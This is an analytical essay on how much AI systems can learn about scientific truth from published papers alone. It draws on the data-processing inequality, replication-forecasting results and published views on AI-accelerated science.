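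Today's models may not make that correction without prompting. Bao and colleagues gave 26 language models the background and central puzzle of recent preprints and asked for hypotheses. Scientists seldom propose that something has no effect, but every model did so even less often, including two systems that could search the web. The study tested what models suggest, which may differ from what they would say if asked how likely a claim is to be true.

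Bao and colleagues also had models rate the hypotheses, and no model's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any quality, including the probability of being true. After training on scientists' ratings, a fairly small model picked the hypothesis a scientist had thought more probable from a pair 67% of the time in both biology and social science, where guessing would get 50%. Part of the shortfall therefore came from training. But the scientists' ratings were opinions, so the test does not measure how well any of the models would predict experimental results.

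### Two identical papers

Even a perfect reasoner can't get more information about the truth from a set of papers than they contain. Suppose laboratories A and B each report that a drug kills cells from a certain liver cancer line. Both got their cells from another laboratory, and neither checked which line they were. A's cells are the liver line, but B's are HeLa, a cervical cancer line. The drug kills both equally well, and the two papers are identical except for the authors' names.

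If one in six second-hand cell lines is misidentified, a reader should give each paper about an 83% chance of describing liver cancer cells. No method of analysis can justify a higher figure for paper A than for paper B, because each paper would read the same whether or not its cells were misidentified.

Information theory has a general version of this result, the data-processing inequality. Suppose the truth affects what gets published, and an analysis depends only on what was published. Then:

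Information the analysis holds about the truth ≤ information the publications hold about the truth

"Information" here means how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality still holds if the analysis runs longer or on a more capable system.

Suppose laboratory C genotypes a sample of B's cells and publishes a paper reporting that they are HeLa. If such tests are wrong one time in a hundred, the chance that B used liver cells falls from 83% to about 5%. The figure for A stays at 83% unless A's paper credits B as the source of its cells, in which case that figure falls too.

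The answer for B is now in the literature, but a reader has to connect the papers to find it, and C may have spelled the name of the line differently. Better reasoning and wider reading help a reader connect the papers, but they could not have provided the answer before C's test. Bao and colleagues likewise write that reasoning over a literature with missing null results "cannot recover what was never recorded".

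Two real papers are hardly ever identical. B's paper might include a growth curve that is too steep for the liver line, or gene activity typical of cervical cells. The example is a worst case, and nobody knows how many errors in the literature are nearly as hard to detect.

Changes in publishing habits also affect this limit. Bao and colleagues searched the abstracts of about 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025 for claims of no effect. The share of papers without such a claim had been falling, but it rose after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and rose more in medicine, where AI use is more common. The timing does not prove that language models caused the change, and a paper can report a null result without mentioning it in the abstract. If the trend is real, readers learn less from the average new paper about what does not work.

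### How far today's methods are from the limit

The inequality implies a limit but doesn't give its value. The best forecasts so far put a lower bound on it, because the papers must contain at least as much information as the forecasters extracted. The first two rounds of the Challenge covered claims from the same programme, but only the second produced useful forecasts. Unless outcomes from the first round revealed information about the second, the first round failed because of weak methods rather than uninformative papers.

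Replications are noisy, which limits how accurately anyone can predict their results. Suppose 53% of claims are true, and a replication succeeds 90% of the time for a true claim and 2.5% of the time for a false one. Someone who knew which claims were true would still have a Brier score of about 0.06. The best score anyone could get from papers alone is therefore between 0.06 and the scores of today's forecasters, which are much closer to 0.25.

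If forecasts stopped improving with more training data, that would suggest they were near the limit, but the methods could also all have overlooked the same clue. A better test would be to give forecasters something the papers omit, such as raw data or a test of the cells, and measure how much their scores improved.

How much a far more intelligent system would gain from the published literature depends on how much of its information current systems already extract. In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a commenter objected that Amodei seemed to assume AI systems only slightly smarter than the smartest humans, and saw no argument that progress would stop there. Another commenter pointed to Amodei's footnote about "decreasing marginal returns to intelligence". For reasoning from papers, both could be right at different times. If today's systems extract a tenth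 of what the literature contains, smarter ones could gain a great deal, but once a system extracts nearly all of it, greater intelligence would add little.

### The value of sorting findings before testing them

Even weak forecasts are useful to someone who can run a few experiments. In Round 2 of the Challenge, 55% of all claims replicated, compared with 78% of the top-rated fifth. At those rates, twenty follow-up experiments would confirm about 11 findings if the claims were chosen at random and about 16 if they came from the top-rated fifth. Confirming 16 without the forecasts would take about 29 experiments, so sorting claims by forecast saves roughly 30% of the laboratory work.

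The benefit shrinks as the number of experiments grows. With 130 claims, as in Round 2, the top fifth contains only 26. Someone testing 65 would have to include 39 from the middle, where about 55% replicate, and would confirm about 42 findings instead of 36. Someone testing all 130 would get no benefit from the forecasts. The benefit also shrinks if the forecasts get worse. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports replication rates of 46% overall and 61% in the top fifth. At those rates, 20 experiments would confirm about 12 findings instead of 9.

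Sorting findings matters more when a conclusion depends on several of them. Four independent findings from the top fifth in Round 2 would all hold up about 37% of the time, compared with 9% for four chosen at random. But a drug programme can rarely choose its four findings freely, because it needs findings about its own target.

Which claims are most useful to test depends on the goal. Someone looking for findings to build on should test the top-rated claims, but someone trying to correct the literature will learn more from claims near even odds, because an experiment on a claim rated 78% gives the expected answer about four times out of five. The Center for Open Science envisions both uses for automated forecasts, which could direct attention to high-confidence claims and follow-up funding to claims that are "important but uncertain".

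Top-rated findings may also be less valuable. In the survey by Bao and colleagues, scientists thought the AI-generated hypotheses closest to their own were more likely to be true but less novel. If forecasters likewise favour unsurprising claims, the 16 confirmed findings might be worth less in total than the 11. This would happen if a confirmed top-rated finding were worth less than about 70% as much as an ordinary one.

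### Published views on reasoning without experiments

The best-known forecasts of rapid scientific progress from AI assume that AI systems will also run or direct experiments. Amodei predicts that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He lists the need for data among the limits on what intelligence can do, and says that biology lacks clear data more than it lacks data in general. He answers the objection "garbage in, garbage out" by saying that AI should act as a "virtual biologist" that designs and directs experiments and invents new ways of measuring. He is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could happen in one year, because it takes several rounds of experiments to find things that "can't be deduced logically". His later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* keeps his definition of powerful AI, which includes directing experiments.

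Amodei also thinks existing knowledge contains many unnoticed discoveries. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but Amodei says it took another 25 years for anyone to realise that it could edit genes. This is good evidence that reasoning from the literature can lead to a discovery, and a laboratory can quickly check the few facts that such a connection depends on. It is weaker evidence about how many false connections a reader would have to test for each true one.

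William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse directly addressed reasoning without experiments in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025). Their simplest model treats progress as coming from "a priori, disembodied thinking", and research effort must grow at least 600-fold in that model to produce a century of progress in a decade. They accept that experiments, equipment and trials would slow progress, so they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold. Even in their conservative scenario, effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, so they consider a century of progress in a decade more likely than not.

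The allowance for experiments is an assumption, and a multiplier may be the wrong way to represent them. Suppose a project takes five years, one for reading and thinking and four for experiments. If the reading and thinking took no time, the project would still take four years. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a task can't save more time than that part took. But better thinking can also reduce the number of experiments. If sorting cut the time for experiments by 30%, to 2.8 years, the whole project would take 3.8 years, slightly less than if the thinking were instant.

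MacAskill and Moorhouse rely partly on this effect, since they expect AI researchers to put enormous effort into designing the most useful experiments. They also expect AI to reuse existing data and to replace some experiments with simulations. Reusing raw data avoids some selective reporting, but the cells may still have been mislabelled. A simulation is only as accurate as the laws and measurements it uses. Their point that overall progress does not depend on the slowest field is stronger, because mathematics and computer science need few or no laboratory experiments.

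Other writers doubt that a lack of intelligence is the main limit. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, argues that in many problems the main bottleneck "isn't cognitive intelligence", and lists routine labour as another bottleneck. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, compares predictions like Amodei's with earlier technologies whose promised productivity gains did not arrive as expected.

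Narayanan and Kapoor worry that AI will make the literature worse. They argue that the number of papers has grown exponentially while progress has stayed constant or slowed, and that AI makes it easier to produce papers without making progress easier. Their count of papers with errors from machine learning has risen to over 600 in 30 fields. They also think AI tools could help by finding errors in papers and code, and they urge developers to build more of them.

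A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay concerns AI like the language models of July 2025, while the leaders it responds to are talking about very different future systems. That is a fair objection to the claims about careless use, which better systems might avoid, but the information limit applies to any system that only reads. In posts from May 2026 on their site *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor still argue that many "speed limits" separate a new AI capability from its economic effects, though they accept the growing evidence that AI agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

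Researchers who write about AI and missing null results mostly want to improve the scientific record. Chauhan calls for databases of null results, tests of whether AI systems notice retractions, and disclosure of the papers used in training. *Scaling Science* says AI projects should generate evidence on unresolved questions as well as mine existing datasets. Bao and colleagues write that systems drawing only on published literature are "condemned to recombination". The CRISPR example suggests that recombining known facts can be very productive, and *Quo Vadis?* (2026) says it is increasingly hard to maintain that AI systems merely reproduce existing knowledge. But a new combination of published facts can be wrong if one of the facts is wrong, so its value to a reasoner without a laboratory depends on how well others have already tested those facts.
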